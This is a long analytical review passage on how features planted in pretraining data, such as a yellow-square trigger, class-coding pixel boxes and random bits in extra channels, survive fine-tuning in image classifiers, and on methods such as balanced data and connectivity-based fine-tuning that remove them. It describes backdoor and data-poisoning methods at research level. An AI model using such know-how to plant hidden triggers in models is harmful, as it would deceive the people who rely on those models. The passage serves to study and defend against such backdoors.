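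How much full fine-tuning weakens the transfer depends on how far it moves the pretrained weights, and smaller changes would probably preserve more of the bias. Salman and colleagues used the same settings to train only a new last layer and to fine-tune the whole network. This makes the two methods easier to compare, but the learning rate may be higher or lower than a practitioner would choose for the latter.

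The frozen networks were also not entirely frozen, since their normalisation statistics went on adjusting to the downstream images. For an internal signal z, the normalisation step computes

γ(z − μ)/s + β,

where γ and β are trained weights and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the signal over the data. If the square raises z by δ, it raises the output by γδ/s. A change in s therefore changes the square's effect even when every weight stays the same.

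Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal averages 10 in pictures with the square and 0 in all others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If 5% of the upstream pictures have the square, s is about 2.4 upstream. In downstream data without squares, s falls to 1, so adding the square at test time changes the output 2.4 times as much as it did before adaptation. This could make the transfer look stronger than it would with fixed statistics. In a real network, the effect could go either way, because downstream pictures may vary more than ImageNet pictures in some signals and less in others. An experimenter could find out which by repeating the frozen runs with the statistics fixed as well.

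### What the attack success rate leaves open

The attack success rate counts errors of any kind, so it cannot show whether the adapted network still associates squares with dogs. Research on backdoors usually uses a narrower criterion. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the attacker normally picks a target class, and the attack succeeds if the network assigns pictures with the trigger to that class.

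The difference matters for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, one of which is dogs. If the square makes the adapted network label every picture as a dog, only the dog pictures are still labeled correctly, so the attack success rate is 90%, assuming the network was equally accurate on all classes. If the square instead makes the network choose a class at random, one picture in ten is still labeled correctly by chance, and the rate is again 90%. In the first case the network has inherited an association between squares and dogs, but in the second the square has only disrupted the network's predictions, as it may have done in the traffic-sign network.

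Both networks fail when a yellow square appears, so the distinction is unimportant for some purposes, but it affects how far the result extends to other biases. A person in the picture or a change of lighting does not normally disrupt a network's predictions, so if the square does only that, the result would tell us little about them. In later tests with natural patterns such as chain-link fences, Salman and colleagues plotted which classes the predictions moved to. The same chart for the yellow square on CIFAR-10 would show whether the network labels the pictures as dogs.

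An inherited association could also be partly hidden on a dataset with many dogs, such as Oxford-IIIT Pets. A push towards dogs in general would do little harm to predictions for pictures that already show dogs, unless it favoured the wrong breed. The rate could therefore be lower than on a dataset of cars, even if the push were equally strong.

### More squares upstream

Salman and colleagues varied the share of dog pictures with a square to test whether a stronger bias transfers more. On ImageNet, the original network became more sensitive to the square as the share grew. The bias transferred to the adapted networks even when the share was small, but larger shares did not consistently make it stronger.

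Salman and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that the strength of the correlation between trigger and label does not affect the adapted network's sensitivity. That is a fair reading of their chart if strength means prevalence, but they did not vary the square's reliability, which stayed at 100% because only dog images had one.

Testing reliability would have required putting squares on other pictures too. For example, an experimenter could plant 10,000 squares in each version of the dataset, with 10,000, 8,000 or 5,000 of them on dogs. If only 1,180 were on dogs, the square would carry no information about whether a picture shows a dog, because 11.8% of all the pictures do. A network trained on the version with 5,000 would often see squares on cars and teapots, which would give it a reason not to treat them as a sign of a dog. The published experiment varied prevalence instead,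 which matters less than reliability in the linear model over a long training run.

Salman and colleagues also measured the trend after adaptation on only one downstream dataset, CIFAR-10, according to the captions in the web version of their paper. The captions describe the five repetitions only as random trials. If these repeated the adaptation but not the pretraining, the result for each share would come from a single pretrained network, and chance variation among those few networks could hide a moderate trend.

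If the trend really is absent, the reason may be that adaptation discards the last layer. The original network's sensitivity depends on how strongly the earlier layers respond to the square and how strongly the last layer connects that response with dogs. Perhaps a small share of squares is enough for the earlier layers to respond to them, and further squares mostly strengthen the connection in the last layer. The original network would then become more sensitive with every increase in the share, while the adapted networks would all start from about the same representation.

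The traffic-sign experiment fits this explanation. When Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons directly, more of the trigger's effect survived the retraining, so the strength of the response inside the retained layers mattered there. But they multiplied weights by 10 or 100, a far larger change than a few more squares in the data would produce. One could test the explanation on the ImageNet networks by measuring, at each planted share, how far the square moves the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 passes to its last layer. If the explanation is right, the shift should hardly grow with the share.

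### Squares in the downstream data

Salman and colleagues next tried balanced data, adding squares at random across all the downstream classes.

Balanced data removed the bias when every layer was trained, but could not fully remove it when the features were frozen. This is probably the paper's most useful result for practitioners, because it implies that the right data are not enough if most of the network is frozen.

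The result with frozen features may mean that ResNet-18 does not separate the square from the features the task needs well enough for a new last layer to cancel the square's effect. A new last layer may also have been able to cancel it, but training was too short or weight decay prevented it. Training the last layer for much longer without weight decay could distinguish these explanations. If the bias then disappeared, that would show that the representation was adequate.

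The normalisation statistics also complicate this comparison. In the invented example, a square on half of the downstream pictures would raise s from 1 to about 5, which would shrink the square's effect on the output about fivefold before the last layer had learned anything. This rescaling could account for part of any improvement that balanced data bring to a "frozen" network, so a network with fully fixed statistics might keep even more of the bias.

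Balanced data provide counterexamples, but they also accustom the network to pictures partly covered by a square, so it makes fewer of the errors that even a control makes. The control therefore has to train on the same balanced data. Without that comparison, a low attack success rate could simply mean that the network has learned to ignore a covered corner.

The success with full fine-tuning agrees with Wang and Russakovsky, who also trained every layer and found that modest changes to the downstream data could correct an inherited bias. But it may not extend to every feature. In Salman and colleagues' experiment with age and gender, some bias survived balanced data even with full fine-tuning. A yellow square occupies a fixed patch of the image and is unrelated to the object, so a network can stop using it without losing useful information. Gender affects the whole face and overlaps with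 the visible signs of age, which makes it harder to unlearn.

### Why the datasets do not show how much data it takes

The paper's eleven downstream collections differ greatly in size, so comparing them might show how the bias depends on the amount of data. The table below lists seven of them, with two calculated columns added.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images per class | Batches of 1,024 per pass |
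|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 2,040 | 102 | 20 | 2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,680 | 37 | 99 | 4 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 196 | 42 | 8 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 397 | 50 | 20 |
| Birdsnap | 32,677 | 500 | 65 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 49 |
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 101 | 750 | 74 |

The datasets differ in almost everything else as well as the number of images. CIFAR-10 has 250 times as many pictures per class as Flowers, and its classes, such as ships and horses, are easier to tell apart than 196 models of car. When classes look alike, the network gives them similar scores, so a small push from the square is enough to change its answer. Subtracting the control's error rate removes the errors that a covered corner causes in any network, but an equally strong push from the planted square would still change the answer for more cars than ships.

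The number of weight updates changes too, since one pass through Food-101 takes 37 times as many batches as one pass through Flowers. A lower attack success rate on Food-101 could come from the extra updates, the extra pictures or the nature of the task, and comparing datasets cannot separate these causes. A simple experiment could separate them by adapting the same pretrained network to random subsets of one dataset, say 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, with the same number of updates in each run.

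### Other architectures

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues report an important limit to the claim that biases survive full fine-tuning. They repeated the basic experiment with several other standard architectures from the PyTorch library, again with one planted network and one control for each, using CIFAR-10 without squares as the downstream dataset. The bias transferred in all of them when the features were frozen, but when every layer was trained, it seemed to transfer less in the other architectures than in ResNet-18.

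All the other trigger experiments use ResNet-18, so the evidence for transfer under full fine-tuning comes mostly from the least resistant architecture that Salman and colleagues tried. This brings their result closer to the survey's claim than the main text suggests. The finding for frozen features does not have this weakness.

It isn't clear what makes ResNet-18 different. Size may be the reason, since Salman and colleagues halved the batch size to 512 to fit the other networks into memory, which implies that at least some of them needed more memory. But the architectures also differ in depth and layout. Halving the batch size also roughly doubles the number of weight updates per pass through the data, so the appendix runs aren't directly comparable with those in the main text. The ranking is also based on only one downstream dataset.

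There has been little follow-up work in vision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes research on bias transfer as mostly about language and names Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision, though it omits Wang and Russakovsky. Some recent studies of vision transformers bear on the architecture question. These networks divide a picture into patches and use units called attention heads to compute how much each patch should draw on the others. None of the studies below repeats the yellow-square experiment, so they can support or weaken its conclusions only indirectly.

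*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) conflicts most directly with the appendix. It reports that a vision transformer kept a planted trigger better than a ResNet-18 did under limited fine-tuning on clean data. That fine-tuning used the original task and changed only the fully connected layers, whereas the appendix covers training every layer on a new task. Both rankings can be right, but together they are a reason not to assume that a newer architecture will lose a planted feature more easily.

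*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer for chest X-rays in which one attention head responds to the text annotations in the corner of the image. The head responded to them in 61.5% of the images before full fine-tuning and in 62.5% afterwards, including 121 of the 123 images where it had originally done so. The annotations were correlated with disease in the downstream data, so fine-tuning rewarded the head for responding to them. Salman and colleagues' downstream data gave no such reward. The X-ray result therefore shows that full fine-tuning does not remove a shortcut that remains useful, but it does not show whether fine-tuning would remove a useless one.

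The evidence is more mixed for position bias, a network's reliance on where an object sits in the frame. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that transformers pretrained on ImageNet carry some of this bias into downstream tasks. Yet the fine-tuned models had slightly less position bias than models trained from scratch on the same downstream data. If the downstream data have a useful position bias of their own, an inherited one can interfere with learning it, so pretraining may reduce position bias overall. Because nobody planted this bias, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any particular correlation in the pretraining data.

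An earlier paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), did plant a trigger, and found it less effective on masked autoencoders, transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, than on several other methods. The paper suggests two possible reasons: the training method was different, and the whole network could change during adaptation. The second would agree with Salman and colleagues' appendix, but the experiment changed both at once.

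ResNet-18 remains a common choice for research on planted triggers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), which tests a defence against them, uses it by default because earlier papers did and because their clean and poisoned checkpoints are available. Using the same network makes results easier to compare across papers, but if the appendix is right, much of the evidence comes from a network that is unusually slow to lose a planted feature when all its layers are trained.

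## Label-coding boxes planted in small-image datasets

The yellow-square experiments did not show whether an adapted network still associates the square with dogs. Lubana and colleagues can answer the equivalent question because they use the same classes in both rounds of training and their planted cue identifies the exact class. After fine-tuning on pictures without the cue, their networks often still predicted the class that the cue stood for, even when the picture showed something else. How often this happened depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

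### The cues and the data

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. In each picture that gets a cue, Lubana and colleagues draw a box of 3 by 3 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, whose position depends on the class. One position stands for aircraft, for example, and another for ships. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so the box's colour encodes the first digit of the class number and its position encodes the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they join each CIFAR-10 photograph to a small picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and each kind of clothing always goes with the same CIFAR-10 class. The cues are deliberately simple because networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label.

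Lubana and colleagues used 47,500 training images for the upstream data and added a cue to 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of each class, which varies the cue's prevalence but keeps its reliability at 100%. They kept another 2,500 images without cues for the downstream stage, about 250 per class in CIFAR-10 and 25 in CIFAR-100.

The second round therefore only gives the network more examples of the same classes, unlike ordinary transfer learning. This allows a more direct test. Researchers can keep the box, replace the photograph behind it with a random one, and count how often the network names the class the box encodes. A CIFAR-10 network that ignores the box will name that class about 10% of the time, which is the level of chance.

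### Fine-tuning on 2,500 pictures without boxes

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three runs. A medium learning rate starts at 0.01, and a small one starts at 0.001. All columns except the last are for the medium rate.

| Upstream images with a box | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random photograph, box kept | Random photograph, small rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
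| 60% | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 90.1% |
| 70% | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% | 90.7% |

At 60% prevalence and a medium rate, the network classified about three quarters of ordinary photographs correctly, which would probably have satisfied someone who tested it only on those. But when a box was paired with a random photograph, the network predicted the class the box coded for 83.4% of the time.

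The random-photograph test needs no control model because its baseline is chance. For the other tests, the closest thing to a control is a network that Lubana and colleagues trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 47.5% without a box and 47.4% with one, so the box itself had almost no effect on accuracy. But in Dominoes, adding a picture of clothing lowered such a network's accuracy from 48.5% to 31%, even though it had never learned to associate clothing with anything. Low scores with mismatched clothing are therefore partly due to the input being unfamiliar.

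The random-box and random-photograph tests use the same kind of image, one where the box and the photograph come from independently chosen classes. They differ only in which of the two counts as correct, so one can combine them to estimate what the network does when box and photograph disagree. If the random choice covers all ten classes, the two agree by accident in a tenth of the images, and there the network should do about as well as with a matching box. Writing a for the share of conflicting images in which it names the box's class,

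score with random photograph = 0.1 × (score with matching box) + 0.9 × a.

At 60% prevalence, this gives a = (83.4 − 9.84)/0.9, or about 82%. The same calculation with the random-box score gives 15% for the photograph's class. At 90% prevalence, the estimates are 41% for the box and 45% for the photograph, so the box had less influence on the adapted network when it was more common in the pretraining data.

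### Why a stronger correlation can be easier to remove

Lubana and colleagues discuss this for the extreme case in which every upstream image has a box. The pretrained network then learns to ignore the objects completely. It has no ability that it can reuse on photographs without boxes, so fine-tuning has to change the features it relies on. In their experiments, this happened even with small learning rates. They plot these results as curves, and their table stops at 90%.

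A similar argument may explain the trend from 60% to 90%. At 60% prevalence, about 19,000 upstream photographs have no box, so the network can learn to use the box when there is one and the object when there isn't. None of the 2,500 downstream images has a box, and the network already classifies such images fairly well, so its errors are small and downstream training changes it little. At 90% prevalence, only about 4,750 upstream photographs lack a box. The network starts out worse at recognising objects, makes more errors on the downstream images, and so changes more during training.

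The other datasets support this only in part.

| Upstream images with a cue | CIFAR-100, medium rate | CIFAR-100, small rate | Dominoes, medium rate | Dominoes, small rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85.3% | 93.6% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
| 70% | 89.8% | 95.7% | 58.7% | 66.5% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 97.0% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| 90% | 57.9% | 30.9% | 57.5% | 65.6% |

These scores are again for random photographs with the cue kept. They rise slightly between 60% and 80% prevalence, the opposite of the medium-rate trend on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they then collapse at 90%, even with the small rate. At 90%, each CIFAR-100 class has only about 48 upstream photographs without a box, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10, so this is the closest case in the tables to a perfect correlation. The explanation that Lubana and colleagues give fits the collapse but not the rise before it, and Dominoes shows hardly any effect.

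Salman and colleagues also found that planting more squares did not consistently increase transfer to the adapted network. But in the box experiment, each extra boxed picture replaces one without a box, so both counts change together. An experimenter could separate their effects by keeping the number of box-free pictures at, say, 5,000 while adding boxed ones. If the explanation is right, reliance on the box should no longer fall.

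### The learning rate

With the small learning rate, the network followed the box about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, almost regardless of prevalence. A large rate removed much of this reliance, but Lubana and colleagues left it out of their table because accuracy on images without boxes was often rather poor. They argue that a large rate makes fine-tuning nearly the same as training from scratch. On 2,500 images, training from scratch reaches 47.5% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for medium-rate fine-tuning at 60% prevalence, so using a large rate could lose most of the benefit of pretraining.

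More images of the same kind may not help her either. Lubana and colleagues separately fine-tuned for 100 passes on the original CIFAR datasets, which have 50,000 training images each and no boxes. With small and medium learning rates, the networks still responded to the cue much as they had before, except when every upstream image had contained a cue. This agrees with the prediction from linear models that the amount of data without the feature matters little. The comparison with the 2,500-image runs is rough, though, because the learning-rate decay schedules differed.

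The linear theory does not predict the effect of the learning rate, because the weight on a box that never appears in the downstream data stays the same at any learning rate. In a deep network, the same filters process the box and the photograph, so large steps that fit the photographs will also disturb the response to the box.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, also report that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features, including in a dataset that joins CIFAR-10 photographs to handwritten digits. They trained directly on biased data and did not study transfer. In their datasets with artificial cues, between 2.5% and 10% of the training images had a cue that contradicted the label. They trace the benefit to these images, which a network trained with a large learning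 rate misclassifies with high confidence. The downstream images in the box experiment contain no contradictory cues, so this mechanism can't explain what happens there. The learning rate probably matters for different reasons in the two studies.

### What lies between two networks

Lubana and colleagues relate the effect of the learning rate to a property called linear mode connectivity. Suppose θ₁ lists all the weights of one trained network and θ₂ all the weights of another. One can blend them,

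θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

and measure the loss of the blend as t goes from 0 to 1. The networks are linearly connected if the loss of the blend is never higher than (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂), the same blend of their two losses. For instance, if the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the halfway network may have a loss of at most 0.2. If its loss is 1.5, there is a barrier between them.

Two networks can also appear to have a barrier only because their neurons are in a different order. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. But averaging the swapped network with the original mixes unrelated neurons. Lubana and colleagues therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before blending the weights.

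According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks are typically linearly connected only if they are reordered in this way or share an early stage of training. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share that stage, and *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) found no significant barriers between them.

In the box experiments, networks fine-tuned with small or medium learning rates generally stayed linearly connected to their pretrained versions on images with boxes, and the two responded alike in the tests. After fine-tuning with a large rate, or after pretraining with a box in every image, a loss barrier separated the two networks and their responses differed. A small rate seems to leave the network in the same low-loss region, where it keeps using the same features. This result depends on the path being straight, because Lubana and colleagues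 could find curved low-loss paths even between a network that relied on the box and one that had never seen it.

They conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them, even after reordering, they must rely on different features. But two networks without a barrier can also rely on different features. For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on images in which an object coordinate and a square coordinate both always equal the label. The weights (1, 0) use only the object and the weights (0, 1) use only the square, yet both fit the data perfectly, and so does every blend of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5). So a low-loss line back to the pretrained network does not prove that a planted feature has survived, and one still has to test the network on altered images.

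Lubana and colleagues recognise this exception and argue that it requires two features of similar complexity. They prove a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, where both features predict the label perfectly but one needs a more complicated decision boundary. If the loss stays at zero along the whole line, each neuron must be active for the same images in both networks. But recognising the complicated feature requires neurons that are active for different images than those for the simple feature, so no reordering of neurons can make the two networks match. Based on earlier research, they assume that training leads a network to use only the simplest available feature.

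*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that language models fine-tuned on the same text-classification task can fall into separate clusters. Models within a cluster were linearly connected, while large barriers separated the clusters, and each cluster generalised differently to unusual test sentences. These results also support the link between barriers and behaviour, but they don't show what pretraining contributed, because the study didn't plant a feature.

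The reason for the link is less clear. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects it to the top singular vectors of the weights, roughly the directions that each layer amplifies most. Random disturbances early in training destroyed both the linear connectivity between the final networks and the agreement of these directions. The paper suggests this is because blending two networks preserves the strong directions they share and cancels those they don't. If so, fine-tuning at a small learning rate might preserve the response to the box because it doesn't change the strongest directions, but this hasn't been tested with planted features.

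*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined the neurons of fine-tuned models. When a pretrained model already had a weakly relevant ability, fine-tuning added a localised "wrapper" around it, and deleting the wrapper's neurons brought the original ability back. This is one way a feature from pretraining can survive even if the fine-tuned model no longer seems to use it.

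### When retraining only the last layer leaves less reliance

In the yellow-square experiments on ImageNet, freezing the pretrained features preserved more of a bias than full fine-tuning did. The opposite seems to hold for the boxes on CIFAR-10. At 60% prevalence, a network with only its last layer retrained predicted the box's class for 57.1% of random photographs, compared with 83.4% after medium-rate fine-tuning of all layers. Retraining only the last layer also gave a lower percentage at every other prevalence.

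The random-box scores complicate this. The table below gives estimates for both methods, based on the earlier calculation, of how the network classifies a picture when the box indicates one class and the photograph shows another.

| Upstream images with a box | All layers: box / photograph / neither | Last layer only: box / photograph / neither |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% / 15% / 3% | 53% / 30% / 17% |
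| 70% | 76% / 20% / 4% | 62% / 23% / 15% |
| 80% | 60% / 31% / 9% | 50% / 21% / 29% |
| 90% | 41% / 45% / 14% | 37% / 19% / 43% |

At 60% and 70% prevalence, retraining the last layer makes the network follow the photograph more often. At 80% and 90%, the network with the retrained last layer follows both the box and the photograph less often than the fully fine-tuned network, and many of its answers match neither. These mismatched answers largely explain its lower score on random photographs. At these levels, a researcher who wants the network to recognise the object despite a misleading box would get better results from full fine-tuning.

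The two methods may also differ in how the last layer starts. For last-layer retraining, Lubana and colleagues replaced the old last layer with a randomly initialized one. They don't mention doing this for full fine-tuning, and the old layer would still fit the task because the ten classes are unchanged. If they kept it, the fully fine-tuned network started with a direct connection from the box to the class, and the other network did not. Salman and colleagues adapted their networks to new sets of classes, so they could not keep the old layer in either method.

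Lubana and colleagues also tried the two-stage procedure that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which trains a new last layer first and then all the layers. This helps separate the effect of freezing from that of the reset. On random photographs, the procedure scored 70.7%, 72.5%, 48.0% and 37.8% as prevalence rose. These scores are all lower than those for ordinary medium-rate fine-tuning, even though both methods end by training every layer. Compared with retraining the last layer alone, the two-stage procedure left more reliance at 60% and 70% prevalence and less at 80% and 90%. This suggests that replacing the last layer accounts for much of the reduction and that freezing has no consistent effect here. A cleaner test would reset the last layer in every method and use the same learning rate for the shared part of the training.

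The box can still affect predictions through the earlier layers after the last layer is reset. The original network was trained to output "truck" for both trucks and the truck box, which would have encouraged the earlier layers to represent the two similarly. When both rounds of training use the same classes, a new last layer that learns from trucks will then link the box to "truck" again.

CIFAR-100 may be an example of this. At 60% prevalence, the network with a new last layer assigned 89.0% of random photographs to the box's class, compared with 85.3% after full fine-tuning. At the other three prevalences, the two methods were within about one point of each other. With only three runs per result, such small gaps are weak evidence for either method.

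### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If networks on the same low-loss line tend to use the same features, pushing a network off that line is one way to remove a planted feature. Lubana and colleagues built a training method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which minimises the sum of three terms.

The classification term is the ordinary loss on the 2,500 images without cues. The barrier term blends the current network with the pretrained one in a random proportion t and measures the blend's loss on images with cues. The term is the average of

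|1 − L(θ(t))|,

so it is smallest when the blends have a loss of 1. This creates a barrier between the two networks, and the fixed target prevents the loss from growing without limit. The invariance term compares the average representation of a class's images with cues to the average for images without them. It adds up the squared distances over all classes and divides by the number of classes. This pushes the network to represent a ship in the same way whether or not the ship box is present.

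On CIFAR-10, the method removed almost all measurable reliance on the box. The network classified 8.6% to 13.1% of random photographs as the box's class, which is close to chance, and its accuracy on pictures without boxes stayed within about three points of the accuracy after medium-rate fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues also removed the barrier and invariance terms one at a time. These are the random-photograph scores at 70% prevalence.

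| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-rate fine-tuning | 78.6% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 8.6% | 21.2% | 12.1% |
| Without the barrier term | 18.6% | 88.9% | 29.2% |
| Without the invariance term | 8.3% | 25.5% | 10.6% |
| Chance | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The best evidence for the barrier comes from CIFAR-100, where the method hardly works without it. On CIFAR-10, the invariance term achieves most of the reduction without a barrier. Even the full method leaves models relying a good deal on the cue in CIFAR-100, where the score rises from 14.6% at 60% prevalence to 46.0% at 90%. Lubana and colleagues' claim that the method makes representations "completely invariant" to cues is therefore too strong for that dataset.

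They use Dominoes to explain the role of the invariance term. Without it, accuracy at 70% prevalence was 74.6% on photographs alone but only 28.2% with matching clothing attached. They conclude that the network can learn to avoid the class that the cue points to. But accuracy with random clothing was about as low (24.9%), which suggests that any clothing picture, matching or not, disrupted the network. Some avoidance may also contribute, since the random-photograph score falls slightly below chance at 80% and 90% prevalence.

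The main practical obstacle is that both added terms need labelled images that contain the cue. A researcher who downloads a model trained on a proprietary collection may not have such images, or even know what the cue is. Using these images also makes the comparison with the other methods uneven, since those methods used only the 2,500 clean images. Someone who can recognise the cue and add it to images could instead place it at random in the downstream data. Balancing the data this way removed the yellow-square bias under full fine-tuning, but Lubana and colleagues did not include this simpler remedy in their comparison.

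Later work has mostly cited or adapted the method. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) presents it as a way to steer models away from spurious correlations. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues adapt it to unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained network, and find that several earlier methods only hid that influence. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning on only the remaining pictures raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a network retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%.

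Resistance to this kind of recovery depended on how far the unlearned network's weights had moved from the original and on whether the two networks were still linearly connected. Siddiqui and colleagues' own methods, including the adapted version of connectivity-based fine-tuning, pushed the weights further away and resisted recovery better. This evidence comes from a related problem, but it supports the idea behind the barrier term. It also suggests fine-tuning the corrected networks once more on ordinary pictures to check whether they start following the box again, which Lubana and colleagues did not test.

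## Features planted in pretraining without labels

The networks in the experiments with squares and boxes were trained with labels, and they learned the planted features because those features predicted a label. Many image models are now pretrained without labels, on photographs alone or with captions. A planted feature can transfer from this kind of pretraining too, but the network learns it for a different reason.

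### Matching pairs

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to recognise which inputs belong together. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, study a common version called SimCLR. For each photograph in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies, for example by cropping them at random and changing their colours. An encoder turns each copy into a representation h, and a small extra network turns h into a vector z. If copy j is the partner of copy i, the loss for i is

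−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over every copy in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when a copy is much more similar to its partner than to copies of other photographs. After pretraining, the researcher discards the extra network and usually trains a linear classifier on h with labelled images. This is frozen-feature transfer, and the classifier is often called a linear probe.

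A planted feature helps an encoder lower the loss if both copies of a photograph share it and most other photographs in the batch don't. A yellow square on every photograph wouldn't help, because it doesn't distinguish one photograph from another. A different serial number on every photograph would help most, since an encoder that reads the numbers can match all the pairs without learning anything about the objects.

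An encoder can use a natural feature to match two crops of one photograph, just as it could use a serial number. The crops tend to have similar colours, for example, so SimCLR changes the colours at random to keep the encoder from matching them by colour alone. Researchers can choose such an alteration only for a feature they know about.

### How an easy feature displaces a useful one

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) defines feature suppression as occurring when a model uses only some of the predictive features in its input, often the simpler ones. It finds that the choice of pairs affects which features a contrastive encoder learns.

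Chen and colleagues planted competing features to measure this. In one experiment, they put two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on these images and then trained linear classifiers on images with a single digit. The table shows the accuracy on the small digit.

| Width of the other digit in pretraining | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Pretrained with labels |
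|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the encoder had kept almost no usable information about the small digit. It still recognised the 80-pixel digit 99.4% of the time. SimCLR's accuracy stayed near 99% with up to eight equal-sized digits on the canvas, so crowding alone doesn't explain the loss. A large digit probably survives random cropping in both copies more often than a small one, which would make it more reliable for matching pairs.

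In another experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled exactly how much information the planted feature carried. They added extra channels to each image, beside the red, green and blue ones, and stored a random binary number in them. SimCLR's alterations didn't change these channels, so both altered copies of an image kept the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely.

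A few bits are enough because an encoder that reads only the numbers can match nearly every pair. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 photographs, any one photograph has about a 3% chance of sharing its number with another. Learning about the objects would hardly reduce the loss further. Shared numbers are more common in a larger batch, but each added bit doubles the batch size needed to keep them equally common. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. Other contrastive losses didn't prevent the suppression either.

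They also pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs. As they increased the number of different digit images, linear classifiers on the SimCLR encoder got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet classes. A network trained with ImageNet labels was hardly affected, presumably because the digits didn't predict those labels.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes feature suppression to limited space in the representation. In its simplified model, an encoder that outputs p numbers keeps the p features that best distinguish the training images, so it loses the class feature if p irrelevant features distinguish them better. In tests on handwritten digits with random bits added, a larger representation reduced the suppression. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that few methods specifically address suppression, and proposes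 training in stages that add new features while keeping the old ones.

Pairing images with captions does not prevent a planted feature from suppressing others. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) put the same meaningless identifier on an image and its caption. They trained a small model from scratch on such pairs and fine-tuned CLIP on them, and both models mainly learned to match the identifiers. CLIP did so even though it already had useful features before fine-tuning. Two methods for reducing such shortcuts helped only partly.

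Methods that don't match pairs may be less vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found that the random bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Reading the bits doesn't help it reconstruct the colours. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that reconstruction is the better choice when irrelevant features vary little and researchers don't know which alterations would remove them. It recommends matching the representations of altered copies when the irrelevant features vary a lot.

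Some newer methods hide part of an input and predict its representation from the rest. Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* that these methods allow a shortcut when simple cues are enough to recover the hidden part, and they test this in 151 pretraining runs. On video, hiding whole frames worked worst, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. They varied what was hidden and planted no features, but a logo that stays in one corner throughout a video would presumably be just as easy to recover.

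### Harm when the feature is absent

A planted feature can harm an adapted model by steering its predictions or by suppressing useful information. A yellow square that steers predictions changes the model's answer only when the square appears, and the model still has the information it needs. If the feature has suppressed useful information, the model lacks that information even when the feature is absent. In the experiment with two digits, accuracy on the small digit fell to about 20% even though the test images contained no large digit.

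If a frozen encoder has completely discarded some information, more downstream data cannot restore it, because no new last layer can separate images that have the same representation. Low accuracy with a linear classifier doesn't prove that the information is completely gone, though, because a more complex classifier might still extract some of it.

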